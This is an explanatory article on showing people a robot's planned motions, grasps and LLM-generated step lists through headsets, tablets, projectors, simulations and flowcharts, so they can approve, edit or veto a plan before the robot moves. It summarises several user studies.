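# Previewing a robot's plan so that a person can correct it before the robot moves

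## What it means to preview a robot's plan before it moves

A robot preview shows a person what a robot is about to do before any part of it moves. It may be a path drawn in the air in front of the arm, an animation on a screen or a written list of steps. The person then approves, changes or refuses the plan. Engineers build these displays because robot arms give few clues about where they will go next. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* that people cannot easily predict the motions of industrial robots, and most factories therefore keep the robots apart from human workers. The software has usually worked out the motion in advance, though, so the difficulty lies in showing it to the person.

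A robot arm is mounted on a kitchen table, with a cup, a bowl and an open box in front of it. A user wearing a headset tells it to put the cup in the box. The software computes a path, and the headset shows pale copies of the arm along it, with one at the cup, several above the table and one over the box. One of the middle copies passes through the bowl, so the user rejects the path and asks for another. The new path runs higher, and the user says "move". The arm puts the cup in the box without moving the bowl.

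Software can plan a path through a bowl because it steers only around the obstacles in its model of the scene. That model usually comes from cameras, which can miss an object or put it in the wrong place. The user can see the real bowl and also knows what the request meant, which no camera records. A preview is useful to the extent that it lets the user apply this knowledge before the arm moves.

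### The review loop

The exchange at the kitchen table follows an order that most preview systems share:

1. The robot's software proposes a plan, working from a goal or an instruction.
2. A screen, headset or projector displays the plan. This display is the preview.
3. The person inspects it.
4. The person approves the plan, edits it or vetoes it, a veto being a refusal that stops the robot from carrying out that plan. After an edit or a veto the software usually proposes again.
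5. The robot carries out the plan that the person approved.

Steps 3 and 4 together make up the review.

Rosen and colleagues built one of the clearest early versions, for a two-armed Baxter robot. The user wears a headset that shows a life-size virtual robot, and drags it with hand gestures until it lines up with the real one. The user then moves a pair of virtual grippers to the place and angle that the real grippers should reach, and says "plan". The software sends back a trajectory (the timed sequence of positions through which the arm will move), and the headset displays it. If it looks right, the user says "move". If it doesn't, the user can shift the goal or ask for another trajectory to the same goal. The planner makes random choices as it searches, so it very rarely returns the same path twice.

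Asking for another path is quick, but it gives the software no information about the bowl, and the next path might hit it too. *ERUPT* (2025), a toolkit for working with robot planners in augmented reality, lets the user supply such information by placing a virtual obstacle in the scene and scaling it to size. The user then drags the virtual arm to a goal, requests a plan, and checks that the displayed path keeps an acceptable distance from the obstacle before running it on the physical arm. At the kitchen table, the user could put a virtual block around the bowl that the camera missed, and the planner would have to route around it.

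The loop can be split across devices. In *ROS2MR* (2026), students compute trajectories in their ordinary robotics software and export them to a headset only for inspection, so they make any changes back at the computer. The loop can also start from a typed request, such as clearing everything on the table into a box, rather than a position in space. In *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the system writes a plan from such a request, plays it in simulation, and lets the user edit and replay it before sending it to two real arms. In planning sessions of up to ten minutes, the 35 participants ran the simulation 7.6 times on average when they had the full set of editing tools, and 4.7 times when they saw no written plan and could change only the wording of the request.

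### The tools behind a preview

Four technologies recur in this subject. The oldest is the motion planner, a program that takes the arm's present position and a target for the gripper and computes a trajectory between them. Rosen and colleagues used MoveIt, which they describe as the most common planner for robots that run ROS, a widely used set of software tools that robot programs use to exchange messages. The planner outputs a list of sets of joint angles, each stamped with a time. Few people could understand that list by reading it, but a computer can easily turn it into a picture of an arm.

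An augmented-reality headset shows the planned motion where the arm will go by drawing computer graphics over the wearer's view of the real room. Much of the literature calls this "mixed reality". Microsoft's HoloLens, the headset in the Baxter system, combines four cameras, a depth sensor and a motion sensor to map the room and track its own position in it. The preview's accuracy depends on registration, the alignment of the virtual robot with the real one. Rosen and colleagues noticed a drift of several centimetres over long use, which is enough to make a near miss look like a collision or a collision look like a near miss.

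A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that can answer requests written in ordinary language. Used as a planner, it turns a request into an ordered list of robot actions. Schroder and colleagues give GPT 5.1 the robot's configuration, the positions of the objects, the user's request and a list of primitives, which are basic actions with settings, such as moving to a position or closing the gripper. The model returns a sequence of primitives. Six participants reported that similar requests produced different plans, and that a new plan sometimes failed where an earlier one had worked. Approving a plan therefore gives little assurance about the plan the same request will produce next time, so each plan needs its own approval.

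A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, a short run of them at a time. It doesn't have to produce a full path or a list of steps that a person could read beforehand. Designers who want a preview must add one, and the robot might not do what the preview showed.

### Levels of a plan, and the errors visible at each

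A robot's "plan" can mean several things, from a line of text to a stream of electrical signals. The mistakes a reviewer can catch depend on which one the display shows.

The top level is the task plan, an ordered list of steps. A person reading it can find a wrong object, a wrong order or a missing step. In one task from Schroder and colleagues, the robot has to pour one cup into a bowl, move that cup out of the way and then pour a second. Anyone who has poured two cups into one bowl can see that a plan without the middle step is wrong. An instruction to move something left doesn't specify how far, whose left, or sometimes even which object, so the software has to fill in these details before the arm can move. If the plan lists its settings as well as its steps, the reader can see how the software filled them in.

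The task plan "Pick up the cup, place it in the box" can be correct without showing that the robot's forearm will hit the bowl on the way. In *SHRIMP*, a single pick-and-place step expands into nine smaller ones: two movements, a grasp, four more movements, a release and a final movement. Users can open the step and play the nine one by one in the simulator.

The grasp, one level down, is the place and angle at which the gripper closes on an object. A reviewer can see that the fingers will miss the cup, or that they will close over the rim of a cup someone means to drink from. Software can find the first kind of error. Schroder and colleagues' system calculates whether the gripper will be within reach of the object and, if not, substitutes the position that the camera has tracked. The second kind is harder to detect automatically, since a grip over the rim holds the cup well and is wrong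 only because someone will drink from it.

A person can spot a collision in the planned trajectory, provided the display shows enough of the arm. Rosen and colleagues considered drawing only the gripper's path, which would have been quick to compute and easy to read, but they drew a series of whole arms instead because any of the joints further up might hit something. Speech works poorly for previewing a trajectory. A robot can announce that it will rotate the table, but a spoken list of joint angles would help nobody.

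Motor commands are the level below the trajectory. They are the forces and torques that make the joints follow it. The Franka arms in *SHRIMP* run their control loop about 1,000 times a second, and no person reviews commands at that rate. A person can see errors at this level, such as a grip too weak to hold a bowl, only through their effects. A physics simulation can predict some of these effects. Schroder and colleagues give the example of a bowl released at the edge of the box, which may drop in or tumble off the side. A drawn path would look the same in both cases, because the arm follows the plan either way. The simulation is still approximate. Its control loop ran about 200 times a second, and the team had to tune it so that the simulated arms moved like the real ones.

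### Approval before action, and action unless vetoed

A review also needs a rule for when the person does nothing. The robot can either wait until someone approves the plan (approval before action) or go ahead after a set time if nobody objects (action unless vetoed).

Both rules come from a scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer acting entirely on its own. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. At the seventh, it acts first and informs the human afterwards, so a preview would be of no use. A National Academies account of unmanned aircraft calls the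 fifth level "management by consent", and the sixth is usually called management by exception.

The two rules are next to each other on the ladder, but they fail in opposite ways. If the user at the kitchen table turns away to answer the door, a robot that needs approval stands idle, while a robot that moves unless vetoed takes the cup along a path that nobody has checked. The veto rule also depends heavily on the length of the time limit. Participants in the Baxter experiment, all novices, took about 12 seconds on average to judge a single arm movement through the headset and about 19 seconds at a monitor, so a five-second limit would have been too short for the average participant. The systems of Rosen and colleagues, Schroder and colleagues and *ERUPT* all wait for approval.

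The ladder is an old vocabulary for describing automation. Sheridan later explained that he never meant the levels as "a prescription for designing automation", as Canellas and Haga (2020) report in their criticism of similar scales for self-driving cars. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that a single line from human control to computer control makes it look as though more of one must mean less of the other, and proposes treating them as two separate dimensions. Previewing is a fair example of why that matters, since in the Baxter system the software computes every joint angle and the person can still refuse the result outright.

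### Correcting before, during and after the movement

Reviewing a preview is one of several ways to correct a robot. A person can also push the arm aside while it moves, if it is built to yield, or press a stop button. When a person corrects the robot as it moves, both are working on the same task at the same time, which is called shared control. In traded control, one party hands the task over to the other. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces this distinction to Sheridan and Verplank as well. Approving a preview is closer to traded control, because the person has control until they approve the plan, and the robot then works alone.

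Pushing the arm lets the person respond to what it is really doing, without a headset or simulator. But the person has to stand within reach, notice the error in time and act while the arm is already moving toward the bowl. When repair happens only after a failure, the bowl is already on the floor, perhaps in pieces, and the new plan has to start from there. Rejecting a preview leaves the table as it was. *SHRIMP* also keeps a history of earlier plans, so a user whose edit made the plan worse can return to the previous version.

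People still need to make corrections later, because a preview can show only the errors that are predictable when the software makes the plan. If the cup is wet and slips, or a child reaches across the table during the movement, somebody has to step in then. People also miss some of the errors that a preview shows.

### Why a preview matters for teaching

Someone who teaches a robot by instruction or example has trouble telling what it has learned. A robot arm may put a cup in a box correctly because it learned the right rule, or because the cup happened to be in a convenient place. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the remedy as closing a loop, in which the person teaches and the robot then communicates what it has learned, so the teacher can see what it has missed. A preview is one way to do this, and it lets the teacher see a misunderstanding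 in a drawing or a line of text before the robot spills something.

In the *SHRIMP* study, 19 of the 35 participants said that seeing the steps helped them understand the plan. One singled out being able to see where the system had represented the task differently from how they had entered it, and some used the steps to word their next request better. This is teaching in a modest sense, since the plan changed but the language model did not. Task success did not differ significantly between the versions with and without a visible plan. The 2023 review lists measuring a teacher's understanding of the robot during teaching among the field's open problems. A person's report that they understood a plan is weaker evidence of understanding than their catching a bad one.

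## Drawing the planned path or grasp in the real scene

The software that turns a planner's joint angles into a drawing of an arm has changed little since the 2019 Baxter system. Most of the difficulty is in drawing the arm in the right place and choosing how much of it to draw.

### From a goal to a drawing

The Baxter robot ran ROS on Linux. The HoloLens ran Windows and a program built in Unity, a game engine, and neither of these could read ROS messages. Rosen and colleagues therefore wrote a package that carries messages between the two over a wireless network. The package also reads the robot's description file, which lists the shape of every link and joint, and builds a virtual robot from it. Once the user has lined up the virtual robot with the real one and placed the virtual grippers at the goal, the data makes a round trip:

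1. The headset uses the virtual robot's final position to convert the goal from its own coordinates into the robot's, and sends the goal over the network.
2. MoveIt plans from the arm's present position and sends its timed joint angles back to the headset, which stores them.
3. For each moment that it needs to draw, the headset bends the virtual arm to the listed angles and displays it over the wearer's view of the room.

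*ERUPT* follows the same order on a newer headset, the Meta Quest 3. It has more settings, which let the user choose a planner and limit its search time. When planning succeeds, the headset shows the search time and the number of waypoints (positions along the path), and a virtual arm moves along the path. When planning fails, the headset shows an error code. The paper compares *ERUPT* with five earlier immersive planning systems, all of which could preview a trajectory.

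### Registration and drift

The robot measures positions from its own base, while the headset measures them from a map of the room that it builds with its cameras. Registration finds the rotation *R* and shift *t* that convert between the two, so that a point *p* in the robot's coordinates is at *Rp* + *t* in the headset's. A user who drags the virtual robot onto the real one sets *R* and *t* by eye.

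An error in the shift moves the whole drawing by the same amount, but the displacement from a rotation error grows with distance from the base. One degree displaces a point a metre away by about 1.7 centimetres, and three degrees by about 5. A virtual robot can therefore look aligned at its base while the far end of a reach is visibly off.

Designers can use a printed marker that the headset's cameras recognise, so that the user doesn't have to align the virtual image by eye. Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, put a marker in a known place to set the starting alignment and then relied on the headset's own tracking. In *ERUPT*, the user lays a marker on a surface that the headset has scanned, and the software puts the virtual robot's base there. Rosen and colleagues considered tags that would correct the alignment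 continuously, but kept the manual method because the headset had trouble tracking around complex or shiny robot parts. Schreiter, Tan and colleagues also used manual alignment in *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound*, and they list its variation from person to person among their study's limitations.

Even a well-aligned drawing drifts out of place, because the headset keeps re-estimating its own position as the wearer moves and its errors shift the drawing. Rosen and colleagues noticed a drift of several centimetres over long use. Detailed drawings can make the drift worse, because the HoloLens has limited computing power and complex graphics slow the software that tracks the headset's position.

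The effect of a misalignment on a review depends on how the goal was set. Suppose the headset draws everything 3 centimetres too far to the left. If the robot's own camera found the cup, the arm will reach it, but the headset will show the gripper closing to the left of the cup, and the user may reject a good plan. If the user instead set the goal by placing a virtual gripper on the real cup, the headset converts that position into robot coordinates using the faulty alignment, then converts the planned path back using the same alignment, so the two errors cancel in the display. The virtual arm ends exactly at the cup while the real one ends 3 centimetres to the right of it, and the user cannot detect this by inspecting the end of the displayed path.

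A person can check whether the drawing lines up with the real scene by looking at the start of the path, where the arm already is. A virtual arm drawn there should cover the real one, and any gap between them gives a rough measure of the alignment error near that spot.

*SHARE* (2026), a paper on headsets in spaces shared with a mobile robot, reports that spatial misalignment also makes the robot's path seem less predictable. In its user study, a participant and a researcher moved around a four-metre square while the robot came to the participant on command, and the participant rated how predictable its movement was.

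### Animation, ghost arms, line or volume

The fullest way to draw a plan is an animation, in which one virtual arm moves through the whole plan at its real speed. It shows the entire trajectory, including the timing, and takes little computation to draw because only one arm is visible at a time. Rosen and colleagues chose it at first for these reasons, but in early testing their users had to watch the loop several times to inspect the whole path. An animation shows each position only briefly, so a viewer who was watching the gripper when the elbow passed the bowl has to wait for the next loop to see it. *ERUPT* still uses an animation, with the start position in green, the goal in orange, and a button to stop the replay.

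A trail of ghost arms shows several still copies of the arm along the path, so the user doesn't have to wait to see the whole motion. The user can walk around the trail and look at any part for as long as necessary. Rosen and colleagues adapted the idea for the headset from RViz, the usual on-screen viewer for ROS. They simplified the virtual arms because the HoloLens could not draw detailed ones fast enough, and they coloured the trail from light to dark to show the direction of motion.

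The trail leaves gaps, so the viewer has to imagine the arm between one ghost and the next. Adding ghosts narrows the gaps, but Rosen and colleagues rejected a continuous trail as cluttered, partly redundant and slow to draw. If the ghosts are evenly spaced in time, wider gaps indicate faster movement, but the trail then shows the least detail where the arm moves fastest.

Ghosts also hide whatever is behind them. *ReachVox* (Hauck, Abdlkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in virtual reality, where the headset replaces the user's view with a computer-generated scene. Participants played remote operators who had to turn and raise a suspended car engine until a simulated arm could reach a set of welding points on it. In a pilot with six people, ghost arms helped participants see how much space the arm would take up. But the half-transparent arms covered important parts of the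 engine and made it hard to see where the arm and the engine would intersect. The main study left out ghost arms.

In their place, the display showed small coloured spheres around the engine, green where the arm could reach without a collision and red where the simulation had found no way to do so. Twenty people used this display and a version with no added graphics, in which they could still drag the virtual arm to test a point. They took about 50 seconds per task with the spheres and 62 without, and needed about 1.5 attempts instead of 2.5. Unlike a path preview, the spheres show where the arm could go, not the route it will take. They also took a lot of computation. Before the study began, the software tested 2.6 million arm positions for each of the engine's 36 placements, at about 25 seconds per placement.

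The main study did not time ghost arms against the spheres, so the evidence against ghost arms comes from interviews with six people. This evidence doesn't contradict Rosen and colleagues' finding that people judged collisions faster and more accurately with a headset trail than at a monitor. Their participants saw a sparse trail above blocks on a table. Hauck and colleagues' tasks included weld points inside an engine cavity, where a reviewer needs to see a small gap between the arm and something right next to it, and where a ghost arm is most likely to block the view.

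A line tracing the gripper's path hides very little of the scene, but it omits the rest of the arm. Seen from the side, an arm with two 40-centimetre links can place its gripper 60 centimetres out from the shoulder and about 35 above it in two ways. Either the first link rises at 60 degrees and the second runs level, or the first runs level and the second rises at 60 degrees. The gripper line looks the same in both cases, but the elbow is about 35 centimetres above the shoulder in the first and level with it in the second, where it could easily hit the bowl.

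The drawn line can also differ from the path the gripper takes. *EVE* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tablet app for recording movements to train a robot without having one in the room. Users guide a virtual arm with their hands. An early version drew a straight green line from the gripper to the user's hand, but the gripper's actual path was only nearly straight. In a formative study of this version with ten people, three said the line helped them understand where the robot was going, and three others asked for a more accurate one.

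Participants still preferred the line display to the other three versions of the app. Its average preference rank was 1.5, where 1 was best and 4 was worst, compared with 3.5 for the older system used as a baseline. It also had the best average rank, 1.9, for communicating the robot's intended motion, but the differences on that measure were not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues then replaced the straight line with the curve that the gripper actually follows. Five of the ten participants had also complained that the app did not warn them of collisions. Detecting collisions would have required a depth map of the scene, which was too much computation for the tablet, so the new version replays the movement with a partly transparent arm and the user has to spot any collisions. The final app has a line for a quick view of the route and an animation for checking the rest of the arm.

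One result of the same study seems to suggest that showing the arm matters less. Wang and colleagues expected a version that hid everything but a cylinder at the gripper to score worst because it showed no joints, but it came second for preference. They suggest that people could predict how the joints would move because the movement was nearly straight. People could not do this with a planner like the one in the Baxter system, which makes random choices and may bend the arm differently each time.

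A volume display instead fills in the space that the robot will use. The strict form, called the swept volume, covers every point that any part of the arm passes through. It doesn't show order or timing, so the viewer can see that the arm will cross the space above the bowl but not when. Simpler shapes, such as a cylinder, are easier to take in but cover space that the arm never enters.

*Mind the ARm* (Gruenefeld, Prädel and colleagues, 2020) compared a simple volume with two other displays, called Path and Preview. Later papers describe these displays slightly differently. Schreiter and colleagues describe Path as the gripper's trajectory, Preview as a virtual copy of the arm and Volume as a cylinder. Hauck and colleagues describe Path as the arm drawn in connected line segments, Preview as a series of ghost arms and Volume as a translucent disc with colours for safe and unsafe regions.

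The study addressed factory downtime caused by safety sensors that stop a robot when they detect a collision. Its 18 participants wore a headset and did a small mental task in a workspace shared with a robot arm, and they had to give way when the arm came. With Path and Preview, they had to turn their heads for significantly longer to see what the robot was about to do. Volume required the least head movement and felt the safest to participants. With it, they also let the arm come closer before they left the workspace, without causing a shutdown.

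This is good evidence for showing a volume to someone who wants to know when to step back. But the participants were not judging whether the plan was correct. A cylinder that marks the robot's working area would do little to help the person in the kitchen, who has to decide whether the forearm will clear the bowl.

Schreiter and colleagues compared smaller design choices, using a robot arm that carried a mock ultrasound probe toward a table standing in for a patient. The arm moved through four positions, which the displays marked with plain spheres, arrowheads or copies of the probe. Six people watched the movement with each display and rated it from 1 to 5. Spheres scored highest for ease of understanding, at 4.67, but lowest for perceived safety, at 2.50, against 3.83 for arrowheads and 3.50 for copies of the probe. A sphere shows only a place, and participants considered the direction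 of movement the most important information. Copies of the probe also show its angle, but they hid part of the scene.

Participants ranked a row of arrowheads first and a solid ribbon last for showing the path between the positions. They complained that the ribbon covered the real scene, as Hauck and colleagues' pilot participants had said of ghost arms. With six people, the smaller differences in these ratings could easily be chance. The robot also moved in short straight lines while participants watched, so the ratings show how the displays felt but not whether anyone would have noticed a bad path.

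### What a grasp preview has to show

A path can be correct up to its last centimetre and still end in a bad grasp. To judge a grasp, a person needs to see the gripper's planned position and angle, the direction it will approach from, and where its fingers will touch the object. The person also needs to see where the software estimates the object to be, because it plans the grasp around that estimate.

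A simple drawing can easily fail to show the gripper's angle. Newbury and colleagues stored 48 possible grasps for a cube, including four for each face that differ only by quarter turns of the gripper. A cylinder pointing at the face, like the one in *EVE*'s version with the invisible robot, would look the same for all four. This may not matter for a cube, but for a cup with a handle, a quarter turn can determine whether a finger hits the handle.

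Newbury and colleagues' display shows a faint model of the gripper at the planned grasp and a wire outline of the cube where the software has located it. The viewer can see the contact points where the fingers meet the outline. The display doesn't show the gripper's approach. The robot moves to the grasp in a straight line, which is meant to make the movement easier to predict, and slows down for the last seven centimetres.

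The software picks one of the 48 grasps according to how the person is holding the cube, and small hand movements could make it switch back and forth between them. A drawn grasp that keeps changing is a poor guide, so Newbury and colleagues smoothed the choice to keep the drawing steady. Once the user gave the voice command to start, the grasp and its drawing stayed fixed until the robot had taken the cube.

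Sixteen people, all from one university, each handed an eight-centimetre cube to a robot arm until they had succeeded three times in each of four conditions. In half of the conditions, the researchers shifted the software's estimate of the cube's position by about 10 centimetres and turned it by about 10 degrees, to imitate a camera system that works without markers. The participants then had to move the cube into the gripper's path. With this added error, 10 handovers failed when the headset showed nothing and 4 when it showed the planned grasp. Without it, 4 failed in each case.

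These are small counts, and Newbury and colleagues report no significance test for them, but the participants' behaviour supports the result. With the display on, people quickly moved the cube to the right place and then held still, whereas without it they kept adjusting as the arm came closer. Their ratings out of 5 rose from 3.59 to 4.50 for how well they understood the robot's goals and from 3.06 to 3.94 for trust. The improvement in how fluent the handover felt was not significant.

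In this study, people responded to the preview by moving the cube instead of changing the plan. That worked because they were holding the cube. If the object is a cup on a table, either the robot has to change its plan or someone has to walk over and move the cup.

The outline can also mislead. In the conditions without added error, some participants found it distracting when it sat slightly off the cube, though one said the mismatch was less of a problem after getting used to it. An offset can mean that the software has misjudged the cube's position and the robot may miss, or that the headset has drawn a correct estimate in the wrong place. Both look the same to the user, but only the first is a reason to intervene.

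### Headset, tablet, projector or monitor

The headset shows the drawing where the arm will be, from the wearer's own viewpoint, and leaves both hands free. About a third of Rosen and colleagues' participants said they liked walking freely around the robot to inspect the path. Participants also complained that setup took a long time and that moving around the robot was sometimes difficult.

Wang and colleagues chose a tablet or phone because it is cheaper and more people already own one. It shows the robot on top of a camera picture, so the user has to judge depth from a flat screen. Four of the ten participants in their formative study had difficulty with this, and four said the life-size virtual robot covered too much of the view. The final app draws a green mark on the table under the gripper, like a shadow, to show what the gripper is above. It also lets the user move the tablet to look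 from other angles.

A later test with 14 people shows how much depth can matter. One task was to push a light switch, which required precision of about a millimetre. With the older app, people often guided the arm to a point near the switch instead of the switch itself. Everybody succeeded with the new app, but it differed in several ways, including how users steered the arm, so the improvement can't be credited to the shadow alone. A tablet occupies at least one hand, and its camera shows the scene from a slightly different position than the user's eyes.

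A projector can draw the plan on the table or floor without anyone having to wear or hold anything. It needs controlled lighting and a specially prepared room, and objects on the table block its light. Since it can draw only on surfaces, a path through the air becomes a flat shape underneath it. This can mark off an area to avoid, but it can't show whether the arm will pass over a bowl or hit it. In a comparison by Hietanen and colleagues, summarised by Hauck and colleagues, 20 people saw a robot's work zone either projected or drawn in a HoloLens and found the projected version more plausible.

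The monitor is the oldest option, and its image doesn't have to be aligned with the user's eyes. Rosen and colleagues' version showed the robot, the ghost trail and a cloud of coloured points that a depth camera had measured from the real scene. The system still needs the camera's correct position relative to the robot, or the points will be out of place. To see behind an obstacle, the user turns the view with a mouse and keyboard, which many participants called cumbersome or confusing. The user also has to look away from the robot to see what it plans to do. This is a disadvantage for someone working beside the arm, but it matters much less for someone in another room who has only a screen to look at anyway.

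## Presenting a step-by-step plan in words, blocks or simulation

A ghost trail or an animated arm shows one movement at a time. Clearing a table takes many movements, and a reviewer also has to judge whether they are the right ones in the right order. This was hardly an issue in the Baxter system, because the user chose every goal. When a language model chooses the steps from a short request, the reviewer has to check the list of steps as well, and the designer has to show it to someone who may never have programmed.

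### How a request becomes a list of steps

Schroder and colleagues gave their language model nine primitives. Six are basic: send both arms to their resting position, move a gripper to a position, close it, open it, tilt a held object, and wait. The other three (pick, pour, and pick-and-place) are ready-made sequences of the basic ones. The primitives' settings include which arm to use, which object to take and where to release it. The researchers instructed the model to favour the ready-made sequences, which ordinary software then breaks down into basic primitives.

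Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs*, generate a plan in three stages. One model picks out the objects relevant to the request from a list of everything in the home. Another writes the steps. Ordinary software then matches each step to one of the robot's actions, and deletes steps that mention nonexistent objects or repeat the previous step. In their example, the robot has to find a roommate and tell them that they have a phone call. In the model's plan, the robot walks to the roommate, finds the phone, picks it up, turns to the roommate, looks at them, points at the phone, says "I found my phone!" and puts the phone back. The software's checks don't catch the wrong sentence because the robot can carry out steps like these, but anyone who reads the list can see that the roommate never hears about the call.

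A list of steps is easier to check if it resembles what the reader would have written. People tend to leave out steps that a later step implies, such as "go to the broom" before "grab the broom". Porfirio and colleagues compared several models' output with 40 sequences that crowdworkers had put together for household tasks. The largest model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, tended to come closest to the crowdworkers' sequences.

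Karli, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Alchemist*, asked the language model GPT-4 for a short computer program instead of a list. Their software also adds instructions to the user's request, to prevent mistakes the team had seen GPT-4 make. It always adds an instruction to return the arm to its resting position at the end, and if the request contains the word "pour", it adds one to put the container back afterwards. The plan can therefore contain steps the user never asked for, and the user has to decide whether they make sense.

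Models can also drop things the user did ask for. *Forgetful Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT 3.5, Bard and LLaMA on robot programming and found that most errors during execution came from models overlooking information in their prompts. The request "Place the cylinder back to its original position" worked better than "Put it back". The paper recommends a preview tool so that users can simulate a program before the robot runs it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so such omissions are probably rarer now.

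### One plan for clearing a table

One participant in Schroder and colleagues' study asked the system to put two cups and a bowl into a large bin, and the model returned four steps. The three numbers in each position are distances in metres from left to right, across the table, and upward.

| Step | Arm | Grip at | Release at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send both arms to rest | both | – | – |
| Pick and place cup 1 | right | 0.16, 0.24, 1.02 | 0.00, −0.15, 1.21 |
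| Pick and place cup 2 | right | 0.03, 0.18, 1.02 | 0.00, −0.15, 1.21 |
| Pick and place the bowl | left | −0.19, 0.10, 1.01 | 0.00, −0.15, 1.20 |

This participant's version of the interface showed the steps, the objects and the arms but not the positions, so only the first two columns were visible. Those columns are enough to find a missing step, because the list would be one line shorter if the model had left out the second cup. They also show that the bowl goes in last, on top of the cups, so a person who would rather have the heaviest object at the bottom can see the problem at once.

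A user can't spot a wrong position from the wording of a plan. If the model had chosen a release point 20 centimetres to the side of the bin, the steps would be worded the same, and only a reader who knew the bin's coordinates would notice the error in the numbers. Another participant asked for a cup at the upper left of a bowl, and the plan put it 4 centimetres to the left of the bowl's centre and 18 centimetres further up the table. That position fits "upper left" loosely at best, and the user needs the numbers or a picture to decide whether it is good enough.

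A simulation shows the bin, the cups and the gripper together, so a release point beside the bin is easy to see. It doesn't show every position error, though. In Schroder and colleagues' system, one camera supplies the object positions to both the planner and the simulation. If the camera gets the bin's position wrong, the simulated cup will still drop into the simulated bin, and the user can catch the error only by comparing the screen with the real table. Schroder and colleagues ran their study next to a large window and had to keep adjusting the blinds so that the camera could detect the objects.

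The numbers also don't show what happens after the gripper opens. The arm releases the first cup about 19 centimetres higher than it gripped it, so the cup falls into the bin. The second cup falls from the same point, onto or beside the first, and the bowl follows. Showing the second cup bouncing out requires a physics simulation, as with the bowl released at the edge of the box, and the simulated cups need roughly the right shape, weight and grip.

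Even a correct plan can fail for physical reasons. In the robot tests of *Verify2Act* (2026), which uses software to check plans, 93 to 100 per cent of the executed plans were correct, depending on the method, but 17 to 47 per cent of runs failed in execution.

Showing every detail is impractical. The four steps break down into 27 basic primitives. Two of them only move the idle arm out of the way. Twenty are movements, each with three numbers for the gripper's position and four for its angle, so the plan for putting three things in a bin contains 140 numbers. An expert can work out from the four angle numbers that the gripper holds the cups a quarter turn away from how it holds the bowl, but most users would need to see the gripper.

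The opposite approach is to show less. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) examines which steps to give first when someone meets a warehouse robot and asks what it is doing. Participants saw 12 scenarios, each with a picture and the plan in text. The paper's method puts the most informative steps first. Listing the steps in reverse order was as effective only after half of the plan, and listing them in normal order only after almost all of it. A summary like this helps someone who wants to know the robot's goal, but a reviewer still has to read the whole plan, because a mistake may be in a step that the summary leaves out.

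A list can also contain more than the user meant to specify. The table puts cup 1 before cup 2, although the person probably doesn't care which goes first. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) presents a web interface that removes unnecessary steps from a user's task list and loosens the order of the rest. If a plan marked which parts of its order mattered, a reviewer would have fewer details to consider.

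### Explaining a program in words

Karli and colleagues' system writes code, but the chat window shows only a plain-language explanation of it. The code is in an editor that stays hidden until the user opens it, to avoid overwhelming people. A separate panel shows a virtual robot and its surroundings, where users can preview the movements. Users who don't open the editor are judging the model's description of its program, which could describe a correct plan even if the code has errors.

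Ten people tried the system on a mock laboratory task, in which the robot poured beads from measuring cylinders into a beaker. Five were biology, chemistry or biophysics researchers, and five were robotics students. Only one of the five laboratory researchers opened the editor, and none corrected the code by hand. When something went wrong, they typed another request. One of them said they lacked the confidence to examine the code. Four of the five robotics students edited the code.

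Both groups took about 62 minutes on average and made an average of 1.8 errors. The researchers spent about 14 minutes debugging, compared with about 7 for the robotics students, who spent more time reading the manual and thinking. The researchers gave an average usability score of 56 out of 100, and the students gave 68.5. One researcher gave 12.5 after the robot repeatedly knocked things over, and the other four averaged about 67.

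Karli and colleagues attribute the system's main failures to vision and motion planning, and say that these happened independently of the code, so even a perfect code review would not have caught them. The study had no comparison system, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the error count is weak evidence about present systems. The researchers' reluctance to read code is less likely to have changed, since it depends on their training and not on the model.

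### Blocks, flowcharts and trees

A block display puts each step in a box that the user can drag, delete or open to change its settings. Gargioni and Fogli (2024), in *Integrating ChatGPT with Blockly for End-User Development of Robot Tasks*, turn programs from ChatGPT into Blockly blocks, which users can check and rearrange. The user doesn't need to know the grammar of a programming language, but the blocks show the same steps as a written list, so they also don't reveal problems with positions or physics.

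Flowcharts are more useful than lists when a plan has branches, because they can show that the robot does one thing if it finds a person in front of it and another if it doesn't. *Cocobo* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses a flowchart for a wheeled service robot that can travel to a place, speak, ask questions and detect people. The user describes what the robot should do, and the system first returns its interpretation as a list. Once the user confirms the list, a language model generates the code, a flowchart and an explanation in words. The flowchart's boxes contain descriptions in ordinary language, which the user can edit.

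Sixteen people with little programming experience used the system for three tasks. All finished, but only 10 did so within the limit of 25 minutes per task. The average usability score was 72.3 out of 100. Twelve people found the flowchart intuitive, but three had trouble with it, and one of these could not tell what had changed after an update. If the display doesn't mark changes, a person who has already approved most of a plan has to read it all again or trust that the rest is the same. Ge and colleagues did not compare the flowchart with the list or the explanation, so the study can't show which of them helped people understand the plan.

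A behaviour tree is a branching diagram of actions and conditions. The robot rechecks the conditions as it works, so it can switch branches if, for example, it drops a cup. Non-programmers have used behaviour trees for longer than they have used language-model plans. In *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans* (2018), users found them a practical way to define a robot program. But even though participants could see every branch, they were often unsure when something they had taught the robot would carry over to a new situation, and one knew that their program worked without knowing why.

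*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) describes an editor in which an AI assistant proposes behavior trees, using language models and several older search methods, and the user checks them and edits them by dragging parts around. The 60 participants in a study did better at the programming tasks when the editor combined different kinds of assistance. The study tested help with building programs and didn't isolate the value of displaying a plan as a tree.

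### Pictures of each step

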